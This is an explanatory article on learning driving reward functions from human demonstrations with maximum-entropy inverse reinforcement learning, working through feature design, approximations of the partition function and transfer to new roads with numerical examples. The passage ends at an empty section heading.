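# Learning driving preferences from human demonstrations: hand-crafted and learned features, and how well the learned rewards transfer to new roads

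## What a driving reward is, and why one would learn it from people

An autonomous vehicle must repeatedly decide how to drive for the next few seconds. A common method is to generate a set of possible drives, score each one with a *reward function*, and carry out the drive with the highest score. (Engineers often reverse the sign, call the rule a *cost function*, and look for the lowest score.) Traditionally an engineer sets the rule by hand. The alternative is to infer it from recordings of how people drive, and the main technique is *inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high reward, whereas IRL assumes that the recorded behaviour is roughly good by some unknown reward and infers that reward.

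Ng and Russell set out the problem and derived three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Abbeel and Ng used the idea to learn several driving styles on a simulated highway in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004).

### A car on a ramp

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses a freeway merge to explain the subject. Car B is on an entry ramp, and car A is approaching on the freeway in the lane B has to join. To merge safely, B must reach the end of the ramp either before or after A.

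The *scene* is the road layout and the traffic on it. B is the *ego vehicle*, the one whose driving is in question, and the *planner* is the part of its software that chooses how to drive. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot's software as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting, and puts motion planning under acting. By the time the planner runs, other software has estimated the positions and speeds of A and B.

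The planner compares *trajectories*. A trajectory is the vehicle's positions and speeds over a few seconds. Suppose there are two candidates, one that takes B in ahead of A and one that takes it in behind. To compare them the planner needs numbers, and a number computed from a trajectory and its surroundings is a *feature*. Here are three features, with invented values:

| Feature | Ahead of A | Behind A |
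|---|---|---|
| Mean squared acceleration | 4 | 1 |
| Mean squared shortfall from the speed limit | 4 | 25 |
| Closeness to A (1 divided by the smallest gap in seconds) | 1 | 0.5 |

Merging ahead means harder acceleration and a tighter gap. Merging behind costs speed. The features alone don't settle the matter, because each trajectory is better on something. The planner also needs a *weight* for each feature, which fixes how much that feature counts. In the simplest kind of reward, the score of a trajectory ξ is the weighted sum

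R(ξ) = θ₁f₁(ξ) + θ₂f₂(ξ) + … + θₖfₖ(ξ),

where the f's are features and the θ's are weights. With weights of −1, −0.2 and −2, merging ahead scores −6.8 and merging behind scores −7.0, so B goes first. Double the last weight to −4 and the scores become −8.8 and −8.0, so B waits. Nothing about the road or the cars has changed.

### Why tuning by hand goes badly

Arora and Doshi sketch a first attempt at a hand-written reward for this merge. It gives plus one for an action that brings B's speed closer to A's near the junction and minus one for an action that widens the difference. This covers matching the speed of the traffic, but it leaves out how far B should stay behind A and the need to avoid cutting off the car behind A. Each of these needs another term, with a weight balanced against all the others.

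It is hard to specify a reward for driving in general. Abbeel and Ng list some of the things a driver trades off on a highway, including following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe that they could confidently specify a reward for driving well. In practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

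Tuning a driving reward by hand is slow, partly because there is little guidance and partly because every new setting needs checking. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and note that no intuitive guidelines exist for balancing them. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2012), in *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration*, describe how experts set the parameters, then validate them in simulation, on played-back recordings and in the field. They say the result is typically subpar and does not generalise. In their head-to-head experiments in simulation and on a live vehicle, the system that configured itself from an expert's driving performed better than the hand-tuned one and took less of the expert's time.

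If the penalty for closeness is too large, B will wait indefinitely at the end of the ramp in heavy traffic, and if it is too small, B will push in front of A whenever that saves a second. In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) warn that cars can be too conservative or too aggressive in this way, but they say so to motivate their work and did not measure it.

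Abouelazm and colleagues repeat a more extreme example from earlier work by Knox and others, in which a stationary obstacle blocks the vehicle's path and the reward penalizes failing to make progress. If the vehicle loses 1 point for each second it stands still and 100 points for a collision (these figures are also invented), it scores better by crashing than by waiting two minutes. Each penalty looks sensible by itself, but the ratio between them rewards behavior that no engineer wanted.

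### Copying actions and inferring aims

We can avoid the tuning by learning what people want from *demonstrations*, which are recorded stretches of human driving. For the freeway merge, Arora and Doshi point to NGSIM, a public dataset with trajectories of cars in both A's and B's positions.

An engineer can use demonstrations in two ways. In *behavioural cloning*, the engineer uses supervised learning to train a *policy*, a rule that maps situations to actions, to output the action the human took in each situation. In IRL, the engineer uses the demonstrations to infer a reward that explains the human's choices. Suppose a human in B's position, faced with the two trajectories in the table, merged behind A. If we hold the first two weights at −1 and −0.2, the choice makes sense only if the penalty on closeness is larger than 2.4. This one demonstration narrows the range of the closeness weight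 but doesn't determine its value. In general, many rewards can explain the same behaviour, but more demonstrations in more varied traffic narrow the range further.

Cloning stores what people did. The hope with IRL is to store what they were after.

The difference should matter most when the road changes. Suppose a cloned policy has learned to accelerate when A is thirty metres back. On a ramp half as long, the same response may leave B beside A when the ramp ends. A reward that penalises hard acceleration and small gaps still applies on the short ramp, and the planner can use it to find a new trajectory. Abbeel and Ng similarly argue that replaying a recorded trajectory, the crudest form of copying, cannot work on a highway because the traffic is different each time.

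The claim to be tested is that a reward carries over to new roads better than copied actions do. This claim is old, but it has often been asserted without argument. Abbeel and Ng call the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", and say that the whole field of reinforcement learning is founded on this presupposition. Arora and Doshi argue that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in how actions take effect, will probably make a learned policy unusable, while the reward is unaffected. If the new environment contains situations that the old one lacked, the reward probably only needs to be extended.

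That seems right about the reward people actually have, but less clearly right about an estimate of it made from a few hundred drives on one road. Arora and Doshi themselves say that one of the main difficulties of IRL is generalisation, which they define as extending what was learned to states and actions absent from the demonstrations.

Abbeel and Ng compared IRL with copying on a toy problem, a grid of 128 by 128 cells divided into 64 blocks, a few of which gave a reward. The copying rule repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen one and moved at random everywhere else. IRL came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than copying needed. But this was about the weakest copier one could build, since it carried nothing over from one cell to the next, while the IRL learner had a feature for every block and a complete model of how moves worked. The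 experiment is good evidence that a reward can be learned from little data when the features are right, but it doesn't test transfer to new roads, because both learners were tested on the grid where the expert had demonstrated.

Their highway simulation shows more clearly what IRL learns. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style, the driver avoided collisions above all, and the learned weight on colliding was about −0.08. In the "nasty" style, the driver hit as many cars as possible, and the weight was +0.23. Judged by eye, the learned driving resembled the demonstration in each case. IRL recovers the aims of whoever supplied the data, with no separate standard for good driving, so an engineer who trains it on impatient merges should expect the planner to merge impatiently.

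In a fifth style, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, driving through any in the way. Someone indifferent to collisions should get a weight of zero on them, but the algorithm returned +0.009, a slight preference for them. This small error is consistent with Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, which covers how well the resulting policy performs. They say explicitly that the algorithm may not recover the true reward. The error hardly matters for driving on the same road, but it could matter a good deal on another one, where a weight that made no difference before might start to determine what the car does.

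### Who supplies the features

IRL finds the weights, but it also needs features for them to multiply. An engineer can write these down, as in the table above (*hand-crafted features*), or a neural network can form them during training from whole trajectories or sensor data (*learned features*).

The argument for hand-crafted features is that people already know a lot about driving. On almost every road, passengers dislike jerky rides and drivers keep away from other cars. An engineer who writes these facts into the features leaves little to learn from the data. Wu and colleagues used four features in their reward for free driving, so they had only four weights to fit to 80 recorded drives. The weights are also easy to interpret, so if the weight on closeness comes out near zero, an engineer will notice before the car is driven on a ramp. Wu and colleagues want features that are both interpretable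 and generalisable. They treat the two as going together, which is plausible, though an interpretable reward can still be wrong.

The argument for learned features is that engineers forget some of the things drivers respond to. A driver on the ramp may be reacting to A's turn signal, or to a lorry that hides the lane behind it. If no feature captures this, no choice of weights will reproduce the reaction, and the fitting procedure will attribute its effect to whichever features happen to vary with it. Abbeel and Ng partly bounded the damage: if the true reward contains a component that the features cannot express, the learned policy falls short of the expert by an amount at most proportional to the largest value of that component. This guarantees a small shortfall only when the missing preference is minor, and they named automatic feature construction as an important open problem.

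A network can, in principle, learn features that a designer forgot to include. But it has to learn from data even that closeness matters, and nothing guarantees that what it learns will hold on roads it wasn't trained on.

### What "unseen" can mean

Researchers routinely report that a learned reward works on unseen data, and the word covers tests of very different difficulty.

The mildest test of transfer uses new vehicles on the same road. Wu and colleagues took 113 drives across one roundabout from INTERACTION, an existing dataset of real traffic, trained on 80 and tested on the other 33. They count this as a *seen* environment because the test drives, though new, were on the same roundabout as the training drives. A reward fitted to the shape of that roundabout would pass this test even if it failed on other roads.

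The next case is a new road of the same kind. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) demonstrated its learned policies on a separate stretch of highway from the one used for training. Knowledge of particular places no longer helps on such a road, but the road still has lanes, and the features take roughly the same values as before.

Transferring a reward to a new kind of road is harder. Speeds and curvature on a freeway ramp differ from those in a roundabout, and gaps are longer, so some features may take values that never occurred in training. The *unseen* environments in Wu and colleagues' work fall between this case and the previous one, because they trained on merges into a roundabout and tested the same manoeuvre on other merging roads with different geometry.

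Driving customs can also differ between places. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that good driving depends on the region, the weather and the surroundings, and that the best reward weights may change with them. Across the roundabouts and ramps of one city, a single reward could in principle be correct everywhere, so if a learned reward fails to transfer between them, the engineers estimated it badly or chose the wrong features. But if drivers in another city accept gaps half as long, they want something different from a merge, and even a reward inferred perfectly in the first city would be wrong there.

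## Fitting a reward to human trajectories

Suppose two drivers reach the same ramp in the same traffic. One merges behind the freeway car, which required a closeness penalty above 2.4 in the earlier example, and the other merges ahead of it, which requires a penalty below 2.4. With the other weights fixed, no single reward makes both choices optimal. Such pairs are common in real traffic, and a method that works only when every human choice is optimal will fail on them.

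*Maximum-entropy IRL*, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, rests on a weaker assumption. People usually choose good drives, and the worse a drive is, the less often they choose it. The probability of a trajectory ξ is

P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z,

where R is the reward. Z, the *partition function*, is the sum of exp(βR) over every trajectory the driver could have taken, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. With β set to 1, a trajectory that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

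Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain where the exponential comes from. If we require only that the model's drives have the same average features as the human ones, many probability distributions qualify. The maximum-entropy principle picks the most uncertain of them, so that the model contains no assumption beyond the match. This distribution is exponential, and its weights are the multipliers that enforce the match, one for each feature. Matching average features is a sensible target because, if people's true reward is a weighted sum of these features, the model's drives earn the same average true reward as the human ones, whatever the true weights are.

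### What β assumes about drivers

The number β measures how reliably drivers pick what they prefer. When β is zero, every trajectory is equally likely, and as β grows, the probability concentrates on the trajectory with the highest reward. Wu and colleagues set β to 1 and say that this loses no generality. That is right when the reward is a weighted sum of features, because doubling β changes the probabilities in the same way as doubling every weight, so the data can only determine the product of β and the weights. The size of the fitted weights therefore depends on both how much drivers care about the features and how consistently they choose, and only the ratios between weights describe preferences.

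The stronger assumption is that the driver's errors are random. Gleave and Toyer describe the random part of the model as a way to treat poor actions as random mistakes. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, point out that a driver who fits this model behaves more predictably when the stakes are high and more randomly when the options are about equally good. That seems a fair description of someone choosing between gaps of 2.0 and 2.1 seconds, but a poor one of someone who regularly underestimates the speed of approaching cars. Because that driver's mistakes always lead to accepting gaps that are too small, the fitted reward will penalize closeness too weakly.

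Wu and colleagues also assume that all drivers share one reward, and describe the learned reward as an average over the drivers in the data. If half of the drivers are timid and half are pushy, the average may not describe any of them. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, sort unlabelled demonstrations by kind of demonstrator while learning separate weights for each kind. They tested this with 20 demonstrations from two artificial experts on a small grid, a much simpler setting than traffic.

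Finally, the formula is exact only if the outcome of every action is certain. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a shortcut that leads half the time to the goal and half the time to a very bad state. The formula treats the traveller as able to choose the good outcome, with a penalty of only log 2, about 0.7 points of reward. This hardly matters for free driving, because a car responds almost with certainty to its own steering and brakes, but other drivers are less predictable. When someone noses into a small gap and the car behind brakes, a model that treats the whole episode as the merging driver's choice also attributes the braking to that driver. A variant based on *causal* entropy, the main subject of Gleave and Toyer's primer, avoids this error but takes more computation.

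### The likelihood and its gradient

Fitting the reward means finding the weights θ that make the recorded drives as probable as possible. With M demonstrations ξ₁ to ξₘ, the quantity to maximise is the average log-likelihood

L(θ) = (1/M) Σᵢ [βθ·f(ξᵢ) − log Zᵢ],

where f(ξᵢ) is the list of feature values and θ·f is the weighted sum. Each demonstration has its own Z, because each driver faced different alternatives. The first term rises when the human's drive scores well. The second falls when the alternatives score well too, so it is no use raising the reward of everything at once.

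To improve the weights, we need the gradient, which gives the direction in which L rises fastest. The derivative of log Z with respect to a weight is β times the average of that feature over all trajectories, each counted by its current probability. The gradient is therefore

∇L = (β/M) Σᵢ [f(ξᵢ) − expected f under the current θ].

If the humans accelerated less than the current reward predicts, the weight on acceleration goes down. The fitting stops when the two averages agree for every feature. For a linear reward and a fixed set of alternatives, every local maximum of L is also a global maximum, so gradient ascent with small enough steps approaches the highest possible value of L.

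### Three merges

Suppose a driver could choose from only three merges, each described by two features, and took merge A. The letters now stand for merges rather than cars, and the numbers are invented.

| Merge | Acceleration | Closeness | Reward after one step | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (driven) | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.9 | 0.27 |

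We start with both weights at zero and β at 1. All three merges then have probability one third, so the expected features are averages over the three merges, 0.3 for acceleration and 0.4 for closeness. The human's values were 0.2 and 0.3, so the gradient is (−0.1, −0.1). A step of size 10 gives weights of (−1, −1), which produce the rewards and probabilities in the table. The probability of merge A rises from one third to 0.40.

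At the new weights the expected features are about 0.30 and 0.37, and the gradient is about (−0.10, −0.07). Another step of the same size brings the weights to roughly (−2.0, −1.7) and the probability of A to 0.47.

Merge A already has the highest reward, so multiplying both weights by ten widens its lead. Its probability is 0.87 at (−10, −10) and almost 1 at (−100, −100), and it keeps rising as the weights grow in magnitude, so no finite weights are best. Taken literally, the fit to a single demonstration implies that the driver is a perfect optimiser with enormous penalties.

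More demonstrations help because people disagree. Suppose ten drivers choose among these three merges, and six take A, three take B and one takes C. Huge weights would give almost no probability to the four drives that took B or C, so the best-fitting weights are finite, at about (−3.9, −4.4).

The other remedy is *regularisation*, which penalises large weights. If we subtract 0.05 times the sum of the absolute weights from the log-likelihood, the fit to the single demonstration stops at about (−5.4, −3.9), where A has a probability of two thirds. The engineer chooses the size of the penalty, though, and halving it moves the fitted weights to about (−9.0, −6.4). Wu and colleagues use this kind of penalty, known as an L1 penalty, which tends to set weak weights to exactly zero. They say that it compensates for possible errors in the choice of features.

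Oversized weights can keep a planner from reaching its goal. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, fitted rewards to a simulated point that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. One of the established methods they tested kept increasing its weights until obstacle avoidance outweighed reaching the target. In a layout with four obstacles, points that started behind the obstacles never reached the target. Their own method combines the L1 penalty with a penalty on squared weights (an L2 penalty), and it failed completely without this regularisation. This was a toy problem with demonstrations from a known reward, but a driving planner could freeze in the same way at the end of a ramp.

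### Why nobody can compute Z exactly

With only three possible merges, Z is a sum of three terms. A five-second drive recorded ten times a second has fifty steps, each with a steering value and an acceleration value. Allowing just ten settings for each value gives 10¹⁰⁰ possible drives. Steering and acceleration are actually continuous, so Z is an integral over a hundred dimensions, and for realistic driving features it has no closed form.

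For small problems, one can avoid summing over every drive separately by dividing the world into cells and working backwards from the end, storing for each cell the sum of exp(reward) over all the ways a drive can continue from there. The amount of computation then depends on the number of cells instead of the number of drives. But, as Levine and Koltun point out, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the situation. A car's position, heading and speed take four numbers to describe. Dividing each into a hundred levels gives 10⁸ cells, and adding one other car's position and speed along its lane brings the total to 10¹². In Levine and Koltun's tests on a simulated robot arm, the grid method became unworkable beyond two joints.

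Some driving work still takes this approach. *GoIRL* (2025), a method for predicting vehicle trajectories, rounds recorded trajectories to sequences of grid cells to make the backward calculation possible. Rounding works well for questions like which way a car will go, but much less well for features such as jerk, because small changes in position become large changes in speed. With half-metre cells and ten positions a second, moving one extra cell in a single step adds 5 m/s to the calculated speed.

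### Three approximations

Researchers who want continuous trajectories and hand-crafted features have to approximate Z, and they have done it in three main ways. (For a neural-network reward, it is common to estimate Z from the drives of a policy trained alongside it, as *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does.)

**A second-order expansion around the demonstration.** Levine and Koltun replace the reward near the human's drive with a quadratic. Let g be the slope of the total reward with respect to the d steering and acceleration values, measured at the human's drive, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives there. The integral for Z then has an exact solution, and the log-likelihood is approximately

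½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det(−H) − (d/2) log 2π.

If the human's drive is at a peak of the reward, g is zero. If it is on a slope, a small change in steering or speed would have increased the reward, and the first term is negative. The second term is larger when the peak is sharper. The fit therefore favours weights that put the human's drive at a sharp peak of the reward.

The driver's actions therefore only have to be locally optimal. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a poor route. In a navigation task with examples of that kind, their method learned the right behaviour, while the older grid method did not, however many examples it had. For a simulated highway, they used a more flexible, nonlinear version of the reward and learned from sixteen 13-second examples in three driving styles. The learned aggressive style averaged 158.1 km/h, against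 158.2 for the human. They call the results similar throughout, but this overstates the match for the tailgating style, which averaged 97.5 km/h against the human's 115.3.

However, the method ignores every alternative far from what the human did. For a driver who merged behind the freeway car, the expansion compares that drive with slightly earlier and slightly later versions of it. Merging ahead is a separate local optimum, with near-collisions in between, and the quadratic contains no information about it. The weight on closeness is therefore estimated from fine adjustments to the gap, while the decision to yield, probably the most informative thing the driver did, contributes nothing. Levine and Koltun concede that their method makes no use of global optimality when it is present. The features also need usable derivatives, which rules out a yes-or-no feature such as whether the car crossed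 a line.

Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015), in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration*, find the trajectory with the highest reward under the current weights and use it in place of the full set of possible trajectories. The normaliser Z becomes exp(βR) for that one trajectory, and the gradient becomes the features of the human's trajectory minus those of the highest-reward trajectory. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, similarly replace sampling with optimisation, which they present as a convenient approximation because good optimisers for such problems already exist.

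This approximation works well when drivers are close to perfect, so that one trajectory dominates Z. Otherwise it omits much of Z. At weights of (−1, −1) in the three-merge example, merge A makes up only 40% of Z. It is also the best merge, so the approximate gradient is exactly zero and learning stops there, with A barely ahead of B. This avoids runaway weights, but it makes the final weights depend on the initial ones. The method is also slow, because every weight update requires a new optimisation for every demonstration.

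Wu and colleagues generate a set of candidate trajectories for each demonstration once, before training begins, and replace Z with the sum over that set. Fitting then works like the three-merge calculation, but with more merges. The features of each candidate never change, so each weight update takes little computation. *HAD-Gen* (2025), which models human driving to generate test scenarios, also approximates Z with a limited number of generated trajectories.

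Wu and colleagues timed all three methods on their own data. Their sampling method took 6 minutes to train for free driving and 5 for merging. The second-order method took 60 and 90 minutes, respectively, and the single-best method took 1,800 and 1,260. Sampling also gave the most accurate predictions. They also report that the second-order method was sensitive to noisy data and to the choice of features, and that computing its second derivatives could cause numerical problems.

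### How Wu and colleagues generate candidates

A car following a random sequence of steering and acceleration values would nearly always leave the road, so a useful sampler needs some built-in knowledge of driving. The paper's sampler has three steps, followed by a correction.

The sampler first generates paths, meaning the shape of the route without timing. It lays out points along the road and computes three equally weighted forces at each. The first pulls the point toward its neighbours, which keeps the path short. The second pushes it away from obstacles, and the third pulls it toward the lane centre. For moving obstacles, the sampler uses the whole area they will sweep over in the next few seconds. A graph search then collects the paths that hit nothing and whose forces stay below a threshold.

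These paths are chains of straight segments, which no car can follow. The second step traces each chain with a simple steering controller that always aims at a point a little way ahead, and keeps the resulting smooth curve.

The third step adds speeds. For each path, the sampler computes the fastest speed profile that the car's acceleration limits allow, on the grounds that people tend to drive time-efficiently, and uses cubic curves to generate variations around it. If another vehicle is heading for the same point, the sampler does this once for yielding and once for passing. The candidate set then covers both options, which the second-order expansion does not.

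The sampler may produce hundreds of nearly identical gentle drives and only a few abrupt ones, and the gentle ones would dominate Z simply because there are more of them. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues divide the space of feature values into bins and resample until each bin holds roughly the same number of candidates.

Wu and colleagues also trained without this re-balancing to see what it contributed. In free driving, re-balancing cut the mean Euclidean distance (MED), the average distance between the predicted and the human trajectory, from 0.26 to 0.21 metres. It also made the human drives more probable. In merging, the human drives again became more probable, but the MED rose from 0.067 to 0.072 metres. They report an improvement on all their measures, but the MED in merging did not improve. Its increase of half a centimetre is far too small to count against the method.

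### How the candidates change the weights

The reward is learned entirely from comparisons between the human's drive and the sampler's candidate trajectories, so the sampler's design affects the learned weights. Wu and colleagues present the sampler mainly as a way to estimate Z well with little computation.

We can see how much by refitting the single demonstration of merge A, with the same L1 penalty of 0.05, and changing only the set of candidates:

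| Candidates | Weight on acceleration | Weight on closeness |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | −5.4 | −3.9 |
| A and C | 0 | −4.4 |
| A, B and ten copies of C | −7.9 | −9.0 |

Without merge B, none of the alternatives the driver rejected involves hard acceleration, so the fitted reward gives acceleration no weight. A planner using that reward would choose B over the driver's merge. Mehrdad and colleagues argue that methods that sample only small variations of the demonstration can have this problem, because those variations may include too few informative alternatives. In their tests, one such method failed to learn obstacle avoidance, but they attribute this to two features that worked against each other, so the failure is weak evidence about sampling.

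The ten copies of C add no new option, but they more than double the weight on closeness because the penalty now has to make ten bad merges unlikely instead of one. Re-balancing is meant to prevent this. It depends on how one measures similarity between drives, and Wu and colleagues say that their measure, the plain distance between feature values, may not be the best choice.

The fitted reward can also rank a trajectory outside the set above the human's. Suppose a fourth merge, with features (0.3, 0.2), was in none of the three sets. It scores below merge A under the first row's weights, but above A under the third row's, at −4.18 against −4.28, so a planner using the third row's weights would choose it over what the human did. Mehrdad and colleagues note that every method of this family has this weakness, since a finite set can always miss a trajectory that outscores the demonstration.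 After each update, they compute the best trajectory under the current weights, add it to the candidates and fit again. This brings back some of the computation that Wu and colleagues saved by sampling once, but it tests the reward against the trajectories a planner would pick.

The training formula that Wu and colleagues give sums over only the sampled candidates and so leaves out the human's own drive, which their evaluation formula includes. The difference is negligible if the samples surround that drive closely. But with only B and C in the sum, weights of (−10, −10) give merge A a "probability" of about 6.5, and the penalty of 0.05 no longer stops the weights from growing.

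The sampler discards every path that leads to a collision, which may be its most consequential design choice. Wu and colleagues argue that human drivers treat safety as a constraint, so the candidate paths should satisfy it too, and that a smaller space makes Z easier to estimate. Both arguments are reasonable, but this means the fitting never compares a human drive with a crash. The learned weights rank only collision-free drives, so a planner that uses them has to run its own collision check before it scores any paths.

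## Hand-crafted features: speed, acceleration, jerk and gaps

Wu and colleagues use four features to describe speed, acceleration and jerk in free driving. For merging, they add two that measure gaps. They compute each feature every 0.1 seconds and average it over the trajectory.

| Feature | Value at each time step |
|---|---|
| Speed | (speed − speed limit)² |
| Longitudinal acceleration | (acceleration along the road)² |
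| Lateral acceleration | (sideways acceleration)² |
| Longitudinal jerk | (change in longitudinal acceleration ÷ 0.1 s)² |
| Future distance | exp(−d), where d is the smallest distance between the two cars over the next second |
| Future interaction distance | exp(−s), where s is the smallest difference, over the next second, between the two cars' distances to the conflict point |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as a lurch. The conflict point is where the two cars' routes meet. For the last two features, Wu and colleagues assume both cars hold their current speed for the next second.

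### A speed profile worked by hand

Suppose a car is speeding up towards a limit of 10 m/s, with speeds of 8.0, 8.1, 8.3, 8.5 and 8.6 m/s at five successive time steps. The squared shortfalls from the limit are 4, 3.61, 2.89, 2.25 and 1.96, and their mean, 2.94, is the speed feature. Dividing each change in speed by the 0.1-second time step gives accelerations of 1, 2, 2 and 1 m/s², with a mean square of 2.5. The jerk is 10, 0 and −10 m/s³, with a mean square of about 67.

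Now suppose the camera that recorded the car measured the middle speed as 8.35 m/s instead of 8.30. The speed feature falls by 1% and the acceleration feature rises by 5%, but the jerk feature rises by 75%.

Errors like this are common in the recordings. In *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, Song (2026) notes that NGSIM has much noisier accelerations than datasets recorded from drones, and more physically impossible jerk values. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) replaced each recorded NGSIM drive with a smooth curve before fitting, because the jerk of the recorded drives could hardly match that of their smooth candidate trajectories. Without this step, the human drives would have looked jerkier than the candidates, and the fitted weight could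 have rewarded jerk.

Suppose the ego vehicle is 20 metres from the conflict point at 8 m/s and the other car is 26 metres from it at 10 m/s. Their distances to the point differ by 6 metres now and will differ by 4 metres in one second, so the future interaction distance, a gap feature, is exp(−4), or about 0.018. If the other car starts three metres nearer, the difference after one second is 1 metre and the feature is 0.37, about twenty times as large.

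### What the formulas build in

None of the six formulas contains a map coordinate, which is the main reason to expect them to transfer. Lateral acceleration is speed squared divided by the radius of the bend. A car on a 20-metre bend at 6 m/s and a car on a 200-metre ramp at 19 m/s both have about 1.8 m/s² of it, so a penalty learned in a roundabout also limits speed on a ramp that nobody has recorded. (In Wu and colleagues' own fit this weight came out close to zero, so their reward makes little use of the idea.)

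The engineer's choice of formula also fixes the shape of each preference before any data is used. Suppose a driver has to slow down by 4 m/s, and can brake either at 4 m/s² for one second or at 1 m/s² for four. Summing squared acceleration over time gives 16 for the hard braking and 4 for the gentle braking. Huang and colleagues use absolute values, which give 4 for both. Changing the feature's weight cannot change how much worse hard braking is than gentle braking under either formula.

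The speed feature contains a similar assumption. It is smallest at the speed limit and penalizes driving 2 m/s over the limit as much as 2 m/s under. If everyone on some road prefers to drive slightly over the limit, no weight on this feature can move the preferred speed there. Huang and colleagues use speed itself as the feature, so faster is always better and only the other features limit the car's speed.

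The gap features seem the least general of the six. With distances in metres, exp(−d) is 0.14 at two metres, 0.007 at five and 0.00005 at ten. Such a fast decay may suit slow traffic in a roundabout. But if two cars are both travelling at 30 m/s on a freeway, ten metres apart, the second is only a third of a second behind the first, and the feature is still 0.00005. Predicting the gap a second ahead doesn't help, because it stays the same when the speeds are equal.

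Huang and colleagues put the gap in seconds inside the exponential instead. A 10-metre gap then gives 0.72 at 30 m/s and 0.14 at 5 m/s. Neither formula is specific to a particular road, but only the second accounts for traffic speed.

### Dividing by the largest training value

In the worked example, the jerk feature was 67 and the gap feature was 0.018. To make the features' contributions comparable, Wu and colleagues divide each feature by its largest value in the dataset, so all of them lie between 0 and 1.

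That range may not hold on a new road. Suppose the largest speed feature in the roundabout data was 25, from a car 5 m/s below the limit. A car joining a freeway at 15 m/s where the limit is 30 has a squared shortfall of 225, which becomes 9 when divided by 25. The penalty for being slow is then nine times the largest in training, while the gap features can never exceed 1 before the division. A planner with this reward may accept a much tighter gap to pick up speed.

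The engineer could recompute the maximum on the new road to bring the feature back below 1. But the same shortfall in speed would count for only a ninth as much as before, so the reward would no longer be the one the demonstrations supported. Keeping the old divisor tests transfer more faithfully, because the division then only changes the units. Wu and colleagues do not say which divisors they used on the unseen roads.

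A maximum also depends on a single drive. If a tracking error makes the largest jerk value ten times too big, every other scaled jerk value shrinks tenfold, and the jerk weight has to be ten times larger to have the same effect. The L1 penalty discourages large weights, so one bad recording can push the fit towards ignoring jerk altogether.

Song clips each feature to a fixed range, then rescales it using the training data's mean and spread. Clipping stops a feature from going far outside its usual range, but it also makes all values beyond the same limit identical, however different the driving was.

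### Adding courtesy

None of Wu and colleagues' six features measures what a merge costs the other driver. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, had already written one that does. It compares the other driver's cost under the planned merge with the cost in some alternative situation, and counts only increases:

courtesy term = max(0, other driver's cost with this merge − other driver's cost in the alternative).

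They tried three alternatives: the merging car could be absent, do whatever helped the other driver most, or carry on as it was. The choice affected who went first in a simulation where an autonomous car was driving straight towards a junction and a human wanted to turn right. When the alternative was to carry on as it was, the courteous car went first, because the human would have had to slow down anyway. With either of the other alternatives, it let the human go first.

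To test whether people are courteous in this sense, Sun and colleagues took 153 lane changes on Interstate 80 in California from NGSIM. They fitted a linear reward to 100 of them twice, with and without the courtesy term, and used each reward to predict the other 53. Only the test drives count as evidence, because an extra feature will probably improve the fit to the training data. With the courtesy term, the predicted trajectories were closer to the human ones and left more room for the driver behind. Sun and colleagues show the improvement in a chart but don't state its size, and all the drives came from the same road.

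The fitted weights are more revealing. Both columns below set the weight on reaching the target lane to 1.

| Weight on | Without courtesy | With courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 20,800 | 196 |
| Jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
| Steering rate | 391 | 236 |
| Closeness to other cars | 4.37 | 6.53 |
| Courtesy | not included | 98,900 |

The features have different units, so we can compare weights across a row but not down a column. The weight on speed fell by a factor of about 100 and the weight on jerk rose by about as much, so speed counts roughly 12,000 times less relative to jerk in the second fit, even though both fits used the same drivers. Either the speed and jerk weights in the first fit were capturing the effect of courtesy, or these drives barely determine the two weights and quite different combinations fit about equally well. We can't tell which from one set of weights per fit.

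Either explanation is a reason to expect worse transfer to new roads. If a feature's weight reflects the effect of a missing feature, the learned reward is accurate only where the two features are correlated, and they may not be correlated on another road.

Sun and colleagues also doubt that a planner should use the learned weights, because IRL models human drivers, and what those drivers optimise might not be what we want the car to optimise. They suggest that designers might make autonomous cars more courteous than people are, particularly when the cars are empty.

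### Different lists for different roles

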